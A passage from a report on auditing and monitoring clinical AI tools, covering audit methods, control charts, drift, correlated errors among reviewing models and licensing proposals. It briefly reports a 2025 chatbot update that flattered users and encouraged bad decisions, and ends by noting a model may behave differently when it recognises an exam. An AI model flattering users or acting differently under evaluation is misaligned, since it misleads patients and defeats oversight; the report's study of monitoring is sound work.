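A year after the Michigan study, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) set out a method that hospitals could use themselves. The method adapts a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed in 2020 for companies auditing their own AI. The auditors define what the tool is for and what harm it could do. They trace how data reach it and what staff do with its output, and they list the ways each step could fail. To decide which failures to examine first, they score each one for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how hard it would be to detect. They then collect documents and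 data, test the tool, write up what should change and set a date for the next audit.

Testing is the part of an AI audit that differs most from an audit of doctors. A clinical auditor usually starts with a known standard and counts how often practice meets it. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to look for failures that no standard covers, because AI errors don't resemble human ones. By their account, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as finding one abnormality and not looking for a second. Software doesn't tire, but it may learn to recognise skin cancer from the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Auditors should therefore read through all the errors for patterns, compare results between groups of patients, and feed the tool altered images to see what makes it fail. In one audit of a tool for detecting hip fractures, reading through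 the errors revealed that the tool had missed a fracture that was extremely obvious to a human.

Hospitals have been slow to audit AI tools this way. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. Those who monitored a tool mostly compared its results with radiologists' reports by hand. Professional bodies have since begun to write guidance on monitoring. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, from two American bodies, includes local testing before a hospital accepts a tool.

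The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has gone further than most in auditing its AI tools. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing audits of 17 imaging tools that the clinic built itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Two of the most useful findings were that tools had stopped running. The weekly count for one, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero because someone had changed the label on a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. The other, a prostate tool, stopped after a change to the computer systems around it. Staff restored the first and retired the second because another model already did the same job. An audit that only checked the accuracy of completed cases would have missed both failures.

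### A pneumothorax audit from start to finish

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Several AI tools look for it on chest X-rays, and the Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, uses it to show how a department should audit such a tool. The College supplies a protocol and an invented example, but no results from a real hospital. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for the first half of the protocol, from a test of a system built by a 12-hospital group in Chicago.

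In the College's protocol, the tool first runs in shadow mode, analysing patients' X-rays as they come in without showing clinicians its output. The Chicago system did this from February to April 2024. It screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78 as needing urgent attention.

The College's simpler audit covers only the flags and measures their positive predictive value, the share that are correct. Huang and colleagues give enough detail to calculate it in three ways.

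| What counts as a correct flag | Correct flags out of 78 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax | 56 | 72% |
| The radiologist called the clinical team | 30 | 38% |
| There was a call, and the case met the system's own rules for urgency | 24 | 31% |

The system was meant to find urgent cases that nobody expected, so the last row is closest to its purpose. Huang and colleagues explain that in the six cases that led to a call but did not meet the rules, the patient's location and earlier scans had reached the record too late for the system to use. Better software could not have prevented this without faster record-keeping.

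Checking the flags can't uncover missed cases, so the College recommends a deeper audit that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax and compares them with the AI's findings. In Chicago, the reports contained 33 cases that met the rules and led to a call. The system had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain. The system's specificity, the share of X-rays without an urgent pneumothorax that it correctly left alone, was 99.9%, but a system that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

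These calculations treat the radiologist's report as the truth. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts it as a correct negative. If the AI finds one that the radiologist missed, it counts as a false alarm until somebody looks again. The College therefore wants an expert to review each disagreement, which in Chicago would include the 22 flags that the reports didn't confirm. Any that turned out to be real would count toward what the College calls the enhanced detection rate, the cases only the AI found as a share of all confirmed cases. The Chicago reports may also not have been fully independent of the AI. The same model was drafting reports for some radiologists at the time, so a few of the final reports may have started from its drafts.

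In the second half of the protocol, clinicians can see the output, and the department repeats the audit to check whether emergency staff now recognise a pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrives. The flags could have saved time in Chicago, where they were ready about 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the clinical team after about 24 minutes.

The department also tracks how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the Royal College of Radiologists' invented example, the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, so the department reviews the affected cases and monitors more closely until someone finds the cause. The example doesn't mention that whether this rise is alarming depends on the sample size. A rise from 3 disagreements in 100 cases to 8 in the next 100 could easily be chance, but a rise from 12 in 400 to 32 in 400 almost certainly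 isn't.

A falling rate of disagreement also needs explaining. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study covering two NHS trusts, found that agreement between staff and AI rose over time at one of them. The AI may have improved, or radiologists may have begun to defer to it. A department could tell which by having a few radiologists read a random set of X-rays without the AI's output.

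### Acting on the result

When an audit finds poor performance, a hospital has limited options. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, it can add human oversight, restrict the tool to some patients or withdraw it. The developer can retrain the model or change its threshold or intended use. With a conversational system, the developer can also rewrite the instructions or adjust a filter. Each of these measures is equivalent to giving a doctor feedback, and each can cause new errors.

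A tool raises a flag when its score exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* measured this for a commercial chest X-ray tool, in a group of patients of whom 2% had a pneumothorax. The tool's sensitivity was 70% at a threshold of 6 and 30% at a threshold of 10. In 1,000 such X-rays, 20 would show a pneumothorax. The lower threshold would find 14 of them and raise about 47 false alarms, while the higher would find six and raise about 14. If a department chose the higher threshold to reduce false alarms, an audit that counted only false alarms would record an improvement, even though eight more patients with a pneumothorax would go unflagged.

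Instructions and filters are quick to change, but the side effects are harder to predict. Suppose an audit finds that an assistant's draft replies to patients often leave out the dose. A new line in the instructions can fix that, but it may also lead the assistant to quote a dose for a drug the doctor has just stopped. If a filter blocks too many messages about self-harm, loosening it may let through replies it was right to block. In both cases, a re-audit that checked only for the original problem would find it solved and miss the new one.

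Retraining can change almost anything about a model, and acting on feedback can make the model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, partly by training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected from users on a huge scale. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the results of its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

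The best way to re-audit a new version is to run the old cases through it, as Doctronic could do with its logs. One hospital did this after an update to software that measures lung nodules, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The old and new versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of the scans. In about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter the follow-up. Such a comparison shows how much has changed but not which version is right, so an expert still has to examine the differences.

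The tool may need a new audit even when nobody has changed it. In the College's other example, a breast-screening AI began to flag three times as many women for recall, almost half of those screened, after a routine upgrade to the X-ray machine's software. Resetting the AI's threshold solved the problem. The final guidance describes the AI as in use at the time, but the consultation draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, describes a retrospective evaluation, so probably no women were recalled unnecessarily.

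Regulators have started to plan for updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that recent American and European rules let a manufacturer update a model without fresh approval if it first describes how it will collect data and retrain the model, and sets up monitoring of the model's quality in real use. This makes sense for changes the manufacturer can foresee. The hospital still has to check the new version on its own patients, for the same reason that Michigan had to check Epic's model.

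### A model that reads every transcript

The College's guidance leaves out large language models, which increasingly talk to patients directly. Auditing them by hand is slow because a physician has to read a whole conversation to judge it, but another model can read every conversation.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with radiologists' reports. It flagged discrepancies in 5,289 cases, which an outside radiologist reviewed in under five hours. Only 47 contained a missed finding that mattered to the patient. A random sample of the same size would have contained about ten of those 47. But the reviewer spent about three seconds on the average case, and someone dismissing false alarms at that speed could easily dismiss a real one. The accuracy of the flags also varies by condition. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic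 accuracy of radiologists* found that about 6% of flags for missed rib fractures at an NHS trust were right, compared with 46% for emphysema, a form of lung damage.

The same arithmetic supports automated review of conversations. Suppose a service has 20,000 conversations a month, and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. A reviewing model that catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations would flag about 1,015 conversations, 16 of which would contain a dangerous error. Physicians could read a 5% random sample with roughly the same effort, but it would contain only one dangerous error on average.

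In *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had physicians write criteria for good answers in 5,000 health conversations, most of them artificial. They then tested whether GPT-4.1, a model from that year, agreed with physicians about which answers met a set of shared criteria. It scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. That is modest, but physicians agreed with one another only 55% to 75% of the time, and the model did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas. Today's models are much stronger and may well do better. But they can't agree with physicians much more than physicians agree with one another, so beyond some point a higher score would require clearer criteria.

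Average agreement is a poor measure of the errors that the reviewing model shares with the system it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared models' answers on standard tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

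In the example of 20,000 conversations, 20 contain a dangerous error, and a reviewing model whose errors were independent of the system's would miss four of them. If it shared the system's blind spot on half of the 20, it would miss those ten and a fifth of the other ten, or 12 in all. It would also tend to miss the same kinds of error every month. Using a different company's model would help somewhat, but not when the transcript lacks the crucial fact, such as a recent fall that the system never asked about.

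People therefore still have to read some of the conversations that the reviewing model passed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal and that no radiologist would otherwise see. Like Doctronic's monthly samples, this would catch common errors much better than rare ones. If physicians found nothing wrong in 300 of the 19,000 conversations that the model had passed, the true error rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 190 dangerous conversations. Planting transcripts with known errors, as Utah could do with its human reviewers, would measure how often the reviewing model misses errors with far less work, but only for the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant.

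## Watching outcomes for signs of decline

People who audit transcripts or X-rays look for mistakes in how each case was handled. Outcome monitoring measures only how the patients fared, so it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. But some patients do badly even under the best doctors, so the method depends on distinguishing bad practice from chance.

### How many bad results are too many

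Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, worked out how to distinguish ordinary variation in a factory's output from variation with a specific cause. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, illustrate the difference with signatures. Five signatures by one person all differ a little, and complaining about the worst won't improve the next five. A sixth, which a colleague forged, differs for a reason worth finding. Shewhart called the first kind of variation common-cause and the second special-cause. To separate them, he drew limits three standard deviations either side of the average.

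A funnel plot applies such limits to many hospitals or doctors at once. As *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* explains, each one is a point, with its results on the vertical axis and its size on the horizontal axis. The limits narrow toward the average as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If 2% of operations fail on average, the upper limit for *n* cases is 2% plus three times √(0.02 × 0.98/*n*).

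| Cases | Upper limit | Time for a surgeon doing 150 a year | Time for an AI system handling 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5.4% | 1 year | 22 minutes |
| 1,500 | 3.1% | 10 years | 3.6 hours |
| 15,000 | 2.3% | 100 years | 36 hours |

A surgeon whose true failure rate had doubled to 4% would usually still be inside the limits after a year. More years of data would narrow the limits, but Woodall and Steiner warn in *Debate* that pooling results over time can delay detection, because good years offset bad ones.

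The comparison is also unfair unless it allows for how ill the patients were. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) studied a British heart surgery centre where patients' predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainees had the easier cases, and if an operation went badly, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's. Of the trainees' patients, 2.5% died, compared with 6.6% overall. A chart that ignored risk made the trainees look unusually good and one experienced surgeon look unusually bad. When the researchers adjusted for each patient's risk, neither the trainees nor the surgeon stood out.

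Risk adjustment can mislead. A surgeon who describes patients as sicker than they are will seem to do better than predicted, which is one reason the risk score at this centre left out factors that depend on the surgeon's judgement. No score captures every difference between patients. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, from the UK's national assessment of university research, explains that for this reason a funnel plot's limits should stop narrowing at some point. This matters more for AI than for surgeons because a model can handle far more cases. After a million cases the simple formula puts the upper limit at 2.04%, so a hospital with only slightly sicker patients could trigger an alarm.

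### Scoring every case

Monitors can check for decline after each case instead of waiting for the end of the year. In a sequential probability ratio test, they choose two possible failure rates, one acceptable and one worrying. After each case, they divide the probability of the results so far under the worrying rate by their probability under the acceptable rate. They use the logarithm of this ratio so that each case adds to or subtracts from a running score. They raise the alarm if the score reaches an upper limit, and accept that performance is satisfactory if it reaches a lower one.

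CUSUM (cumulative sum) uses the same scores but keeps the running total from falling below zero. Without that floor, a surgeon could build up so much credit over ten good years that a later decline would take a long time to show. The rule is *X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ), where *X*ₜ is the running total after case *t* and *W*ₜ is the score for that case.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 2% and the worrying one is 4%:

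- Each failure adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693.
- Each success adds ln(0.96/0.98), which is −0.0206.

About 34 successes therefore cancel one failure. At a failure rate of 2%, a surgeon has 49 successes for every failure, and the score keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, the surgeon has only 24 successes per failure, so the score climbs. Over 100 cases it gains 4 × 0.693 and loses 96 × 0.0206, a net rise of about 0.79, or 0.0079 per case. It reaches a limit of 4.5 after roughly 570 cases, with about 23 failures instead of the expected 11.

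A surgeon doing 150 operations a year would take nearly four years to reach that point, while a system handling 10,000 cases a day would take under an hour and a half. This approximation treats the climb as steady and assumes that each outcome is known immediately. The floor at zero brings the true average down to a little under 500 cases, and individual waits can be much longer or shorter by chance.

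The limit of 4.5 comes from Steiner and colleagues. At their centre, where mortality was about 6.5%, it would have given a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years. It would have detected a doubling in the odds of death after about 215 patients. A simpler chart of actual minus expected deaths would have needed 485 patients at the same rate of false alarms.

In the 2% example, the same limit gives a false alarm roughly every 18,000 cases, which is 120 years of work for the surgeon but less than two days for the AI system. The system therefore needs a higher limit. Raising the limit lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially but the time to detection only in proportion. At a limit of 9.8, the system would have about one false alarm a year and would still detect a doubling in about three hours, while the surgeon would need more than eight years to detect one.

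### What the charts would have caught

Mohammed and colleagues drew control charts of deaths after heart surgery in babies, comparing Bristol with other hospitals over three periods. They concluded that such charts could have justified action in 1987, but their charts show Bristol inside the limits for 1984–87 and 1988–90, and outside them only for 1991–95. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that an alarm could have sounded after publication of the 1991 national register. That date is more believable, and the unit was still operating on babies then.

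For Shipman, the same researchers found that the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors they compared him with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) gave the earlier date, 13 years before his arrest. By 1985 he had already killed 64 of the inquiry's 260 confirmed or probable victims. Even that early alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had figures for death rates among individual family doctors' patients.

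It is also much easier to detect Shipman by testing his records alone than by testing every doctor's. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, and repeatedly testing them all would make many innocent ones look suspicious. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) repeatedly tested the records of 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999. At one threshold, 33 doctors triggered an alarm, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best reported 12 at a stricter threshold, again including him. The other 11 probably had high death rates because many of their patients died in care homes.

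If the rest of the country were similar, the looser threshold would have flagged about 860 other doctors over seven years, and the stricter one about 290. Investigators could check that many, but only if they started with questions about data and care homes rather than murder. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended the charts as a screening tool. An AI supplier that kept a separate chart for every hospital, drug and age group would face the same problem of many false alarms.

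Health services now use CUSUM routinely. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a hospital alert system, run by Imperial College London, that grew out of the Bristol analyses. In December 2025, NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* announced a national system for maternity units. It tracks stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term. These deaths seldom result from a known medical condition, so the system needs less risk adjustment. Each month, a unit's score changes by the number of deaths minus about 1.44 times the number expected at the national rate. After a signal, the unit has eight working days to complete a safety check.

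NHS England describes an amber signal as representing 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red one 99%. These percentages are easy to misread, because most signals could be false if dangerous units are rare. According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, the thresholds allow an average of 20 readings between false ambers and 100 between false reds. With monthly readings, 100 safe units would together produce about five false ambers and one false red every month. *Annex 3* says that a signal is only a prompt to investigate.

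The system would have flagged four maternity services where serious failures later came to light, including East Kent and Nottingham. Judging that result would also require knowing how many well-run services it would have flagged.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The AI system's great advantage in the worked example was speed, but most of it disappears if outcomes take time to appear. Suppose a failure becomes known 30 days after the decision. For the surgeon, who does about 12 more operations in that time, the delay adds little to a wait of several years, but the AI system handles another 300,000 cases. If its failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, about 6,000 extra patients are harmed before the chart includes any results from after the change.

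In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Jean Feng, Rachael Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a stand-in. For example, a hospital could check how well a model predicts five-day survival, even if the model is meant to predict 30-day survival. This would shorten the wait considerably, but it would miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

Some outcomes never reach the people running the chart. If Doctronic's system wrongly renews a blood thinner, the patient may bleed months later and go to a hospital unconnected to the company. Missing outcomes slow the chart down, but with so many cases it can still work if that is the only problem. If the company heard about a random tenth of failures, a doubling of the failure rate would appear as a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the chart would need about 5,800 cases, or 14 hours, to detect it.

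How often patients report problems can change even when the failure rate doesn't. If a news story prompted twice as many patients to report their problems, the chart would look the same as if failures had doubled. The chart could also miss a real doubling if the company made its complaints form harder to find. Deaths after surgery are a good measure partly because hospitals record nearly all of them. To get equally reliable figures, a company would probably have to follow up a random sample of patients itself.

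### Warnings that change the outcome

A model that predicts harm can also appear to become less accurate because people act on its predictions. Suppose it warns that 100 patients are about to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 episodes. Only 20 of the 100 warnings then appear correct, although the model is as accurate as before.

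Jean Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster it will seem to deteriorate. As staff learn to trust its warnings and respond sooner, they prevent more of the harm it predicts, so a falling share of the warnings seem right. The figures for a useless model that everyone ignores stay steady. If the hospital retrained an effective model on these results, the model could learn that the patients it had helped to save were never in danger.

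The cleanest solution is to withhold the warnings for a randomly chosen group of patients and track their outcomes. Doctors may reasonably refuse if they believe the warnings save lives. Statisticians can instead try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but they would need to know why staff treated some patients and not others, and those reasons may change from month to month. Jean Feng and colleagues found no definitive solution.

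A hospital could also chart how many patients develop low blood pressure, whatever the model predicted. Patients care about this outcome, and the rate should fall if the warnings help. But a rise could come from new staff or a new anaesthetic as easily as from a fault in the model, so the hospital would still have to find the cause.

### Drift and the moving baseline

A model's performance can also change because the world around it has changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group distinguished three kinds of drift.

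| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | What a monitor needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The information going into the model | A dementia test that learned from speakers in one region meets unfamiliar accents | The inputs |
| Target | How common the outcome is | A pandemic causes a jump in pneumonia | Confirmed diagnoses |
| Concept | How the inputs relate to the right answer | New guidelines change the threshold for diagnosing a disease | Inputs matched with confirmed diagnoses |

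A hospital can run a CUSUM on the inputs, such as patients' average age or the brightness of scans, without waiting for any outcomes. This might have caught the X-ray software upgrade that tripled a breast-screening AI's recalls. But input charts also signal harmless changes, and they can miss concept drift completely, because the same kinds of patients may keep arriving after the right answer for them has changed. A chart of the model's accuracy can show that something is wrong, but not which of the three causes is responsible.

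All these charts need a baseline, like the 2% in the worked example. *The monitoring and improvement of surgical outcome quality* (2015) notes that the choice of baseline period is often somewhat arbitrary, even for surgeons. Steiner and colleagues used two years of results, covering 2,218 operations, as their baseline. They recommended resetting the score to zero after a change in surgical practice to see whether the change had worked.

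Each model update requires the same reset, however a new version is defined, and updates can be frequent. Measuring a failure rate of about 2% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 12,000 cases. A system that handles 10,000 cases a day reaches that number in little more than a day, plus the wait for outcomes. A hospital with 100 cases a day needs four months, and the supplier may have updated the model again by then.

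It is dangerous for a hospital to reset the standard when it resets the score after an update, though resetting the score itself is sensible. If an update doubles the failure rate to 4% and the hospital takes its new baseline from the updated model, 4% will count as normal on the chart. Steiner and colleagues criticised an earlier method for monitoring surgeons on similar grounds, because it recalculated the acceptable rate as new results came in and so could miss a gradual decline. A hospital would do better to hold each new version to the rate the old one achieved with similar patients.

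### Peers that fail together

A funnel plot compares each surgeon or hospital with the average of its peers. This works for surgeons because they rarely all get worse in the same month. But if 200 hospitals use the same model and an update doubles the failure rate at each of them, the average rises from 2% to 4%, the funnel moves up with it, and no hospital stands out, so the plot doesn't show the fault in the model. It could still show a local fault, such as a badly connected scanner, and would do so rather well because the model is the same everywhere.

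Copies of a model often make the same mistakes, even though most systems choose their words partly at random and so can give different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of an open model repeatedly on difficult four-option science questions. When two runs of the same model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 61–65% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. When the model reasoned step by step, the figure rose to 74–77%. On mathematics problems without answer options, copies agreed less often on a wrong answer, but reasoning still increased the agreement.

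Sometimes copies of a model don't differ at all, so asking another copy for a second opinion is pointless. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of 30 questions 12 times and never changed its answer.

Different models share errors too, which limits their usefulness both as peers and as reviewers of one another's transcripts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

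Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same statements and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they didn't. If two models each have an error rate of *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong in *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of cases. With an error rate of 10%, both are wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, 3.3% if the models come from different families and 4.2% if they come from the same one.

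In the experiment itself, the benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Under another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' accuracy mattered more than who had made them. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A funnel plot of nine rival models might therefore appear to compare each model with eight peers but provide little more independent information than a comparison with one.

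Doctors share some errors too, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. But a supplier can keep the old version of a model running beside the new one, which medicine cannot do with a doctor. It could give an update to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and leave the other half on the old version for a few weeks. If the update doubled the failure rate, the hospitals would separate into two groups on the plot, while a pandemic or a new guideline would affect both groups alike. The supplier would have to wait for the outcomes before updating everyone, and the comparison would not reveal a fault that both versions shared.

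## Periodic revalidation, and what exactly would be revalidated

When a chart shows that a surgeon's results have worsened, somebody still has to decide whether the surgeon may keep operating. The regulator decides whether every British doctor may keep their licence about once every five years, even if nobody has raised a concern. American researchers have proposed a similar licence for AI systems that treat patients, with renewal every year or two. A doctor seeking renewal is the same person who received the licence, but an AI system's weights, instructions and tools may all have changed since it was licensed.

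### How a British doctor keeps a licence

Doctors prepare for renewal through yearly appraisals. The GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide* lists six kinds of evidence they must collect over the cycle: continuing education, work to improve quality, significant events, feedback from patients, feedback from colleagues, and compliments and complaints. They also make statements about their honesty and health.

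The evidence has to cover everything the doctor does, including private and managerial work, but the doctor chooses the examples. The GMC sets no minimum number and asks for examples that will lead to a useful discussion. A portfolio is therefore not a random sample of the doctor's cases. Besides submitting the evidence, the doctor also has to explain what they learned from it and what they plan to change.

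At the end of the cycle, the responsible officer makes one of three recommendations. According to the GMC's *Revalidation statements*, an officer who recommends renewal confirms that the doctor has taken part in appraisal, has discussed the required evidence and has no unaddressed concerns against them. If evidence is missing or a local investigation is still running, the officer can ask to defer the decision for up to a year. The officer can also report that the doctor hasn't engaged with the process, and the doctor may then lose their licence. None of these recommendations covers a doctor who has done everything required but still isn't good enough. The officer has to report that concern to the GMC separately.

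The GMC received 43,824 recommendations and revalidated 37,177 doctors in 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026). It approved 5,648 deferrals and withdrew the licences of 1,319 doctors who had failed to revalidate. The GMC can also consider other information it holds, but it decided 99% of cases within five working days, so it can't be reassessing most doctors from scratch. The real judgement is made locally, and it depends on a senior colleague having access to years of information about the doctor.

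### What revalidation changed

The GMC commissioned UMbRELLA, a group of university researchers and people who ran revalidation locally, to study the first five-year cycle. The full report, which the GMC published in 2018, draws on records of nearly 281,000 doctors, eight surveys with more than 85,000 participants, 156 interviews and recordings of 44 appraisals. Revalidation applied to every licensed doctor, so the researchers had no similar group of doctors without it for comparison.

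In a 2015 survey, 42.4% of doctors said they had changed something about their clinical practice, behaviour or learning after their latest appraisal. Only 26,171 of the 156,610 doctors invited took part (16.7%), according to the GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report*. Doctors with strong opinions about appraisal were probably more likely to answer. In the extreme case where none of the doctors who didn't take part had changed anything, the true share would be about 6%.

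Most of the changes were modest. The researchers classed 80% of the changes doctors described as concerning knowledge, skills and performance, and more than half of those were about keeping up to date, typically by choosing different training. A few doctors described more concrete changes. One orthopaedic surgeon altered a technique and reported less blood loss.

About one in ten appraisers had formally escalated a concern about a doctor, and 22.5% had found concerns they didn't escalate. This second group said they had dealt with most of those concerns during the appraisal. But the researchers found no statistical evidence that this early help had reduced the number of doctors employers referred to the GMC. Referrals rose in the years before revalidation began and then fell back to their pre-2009 level.

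UMbRELLA concluded that revalidation gives doctors a way to document their practice but may not improve it. Where revalidation did help, UMbRELLA gave most of the credit to a good conversation with the appraiser. For an AI system, the appraiser would need to have that conversation with the supplier's engineers, as with audit feedback.

### Whether re-examining doctors helps patients

American specialty boards have relied more on examinations. The American Board of Internal Medicine used to certify doctors for life, but those who first certified in 1990 or later had to renew, which long meant passing an exam every ten years. This created a natural experiment, because doctors who certified just before and just after the change had similar training but different renewal requirements.

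In *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (2014), Bradley Gray and colleagues compared Medicare patients of doctors certified in 1989, who did not have to renew their certification, with patients of doctors certified in 1991, who did. The requirement made no detectable difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. Costs grew more slowly among patients of the doctors who had to renew, by $167 per patient per year, or about 2.5%. Several of the researchers worked for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the certification.

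John Hayes and colleagues (2014) also found no benefit in *Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification and Ambulatory Patient Care Quality*. They compared 105 doctors at four veterans' hospitals on ten measures of primary care, such as blood pressure control, and those with lifetime certificates did about as well as those who had to renew. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a small difference.

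The evidence for renewal looks better when researchers compare doctors who passed with those who didn't. *The American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Examination and State Medical Board Disciplinary Actions* (Furman McDonald and colleagues, 2018) followed nearly 48,000 doctors. Those who didn't pass the renewal exam within ten years were about twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed. But doctors who skip or fail an exam probably differ from their colleagues in many other ways, so this doesn't show that studying for it made anyone safer.

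The exam may therefore be better at identifying weaker doctors than at improving them. That could be enough for an AI system, provided the exam can distinguish good models from bad ones. A hospital can replace a weak model with a better one, without the years of retraining or the ruined career that a doctor found to be weak can face.

### Two proposals to license clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. It argued that current US rules for medical software suit narrow tools, such as one that classifies spots on a lung scan, but fit poorly with models that can do many different jobs. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) developed the idea further for systems that act with little or no supervision.

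In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained how this would work. A rural clinic that has lost its doctors wants to use an AI model for primary care. The model must first match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It then treats a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians review its cases. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for particular tasks there. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but need a clinician's approval to prescribe.

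Some of these ideas have already reached draft legislation. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, wants states to adopt. The group favours faster adoption of AI, and its bill would make it hard for officials to restrict the new services.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Tests of each skill the system will use | Median human score or better on medical exams | State benchmarks based on a prudent clinician's performance |
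| Supervised period | Pilot in accredited centres | Set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Provisional licence, normally for two years |
| Scope | Named functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Named tasks in one setting | Depends on the type of service and its autonomy |
| Later checks | Yearly rerun of updated tests, plus clinical results | Renewal every one or two years, plus monitoring | Yearly performance reports |
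| What gets the licence | The base model | A specific model in a specific setting | The company |

The exam is the weakest part of Bergman's plan. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice questions for the licensing exam by more than 20 percentage points. Models have improved much since, so an exam set at the human median would probably exclude few serious candidates. The exam also presents the relevant facts in writing, which real patients don't. A model may also recognise that it is sitting an exam and behave differently.

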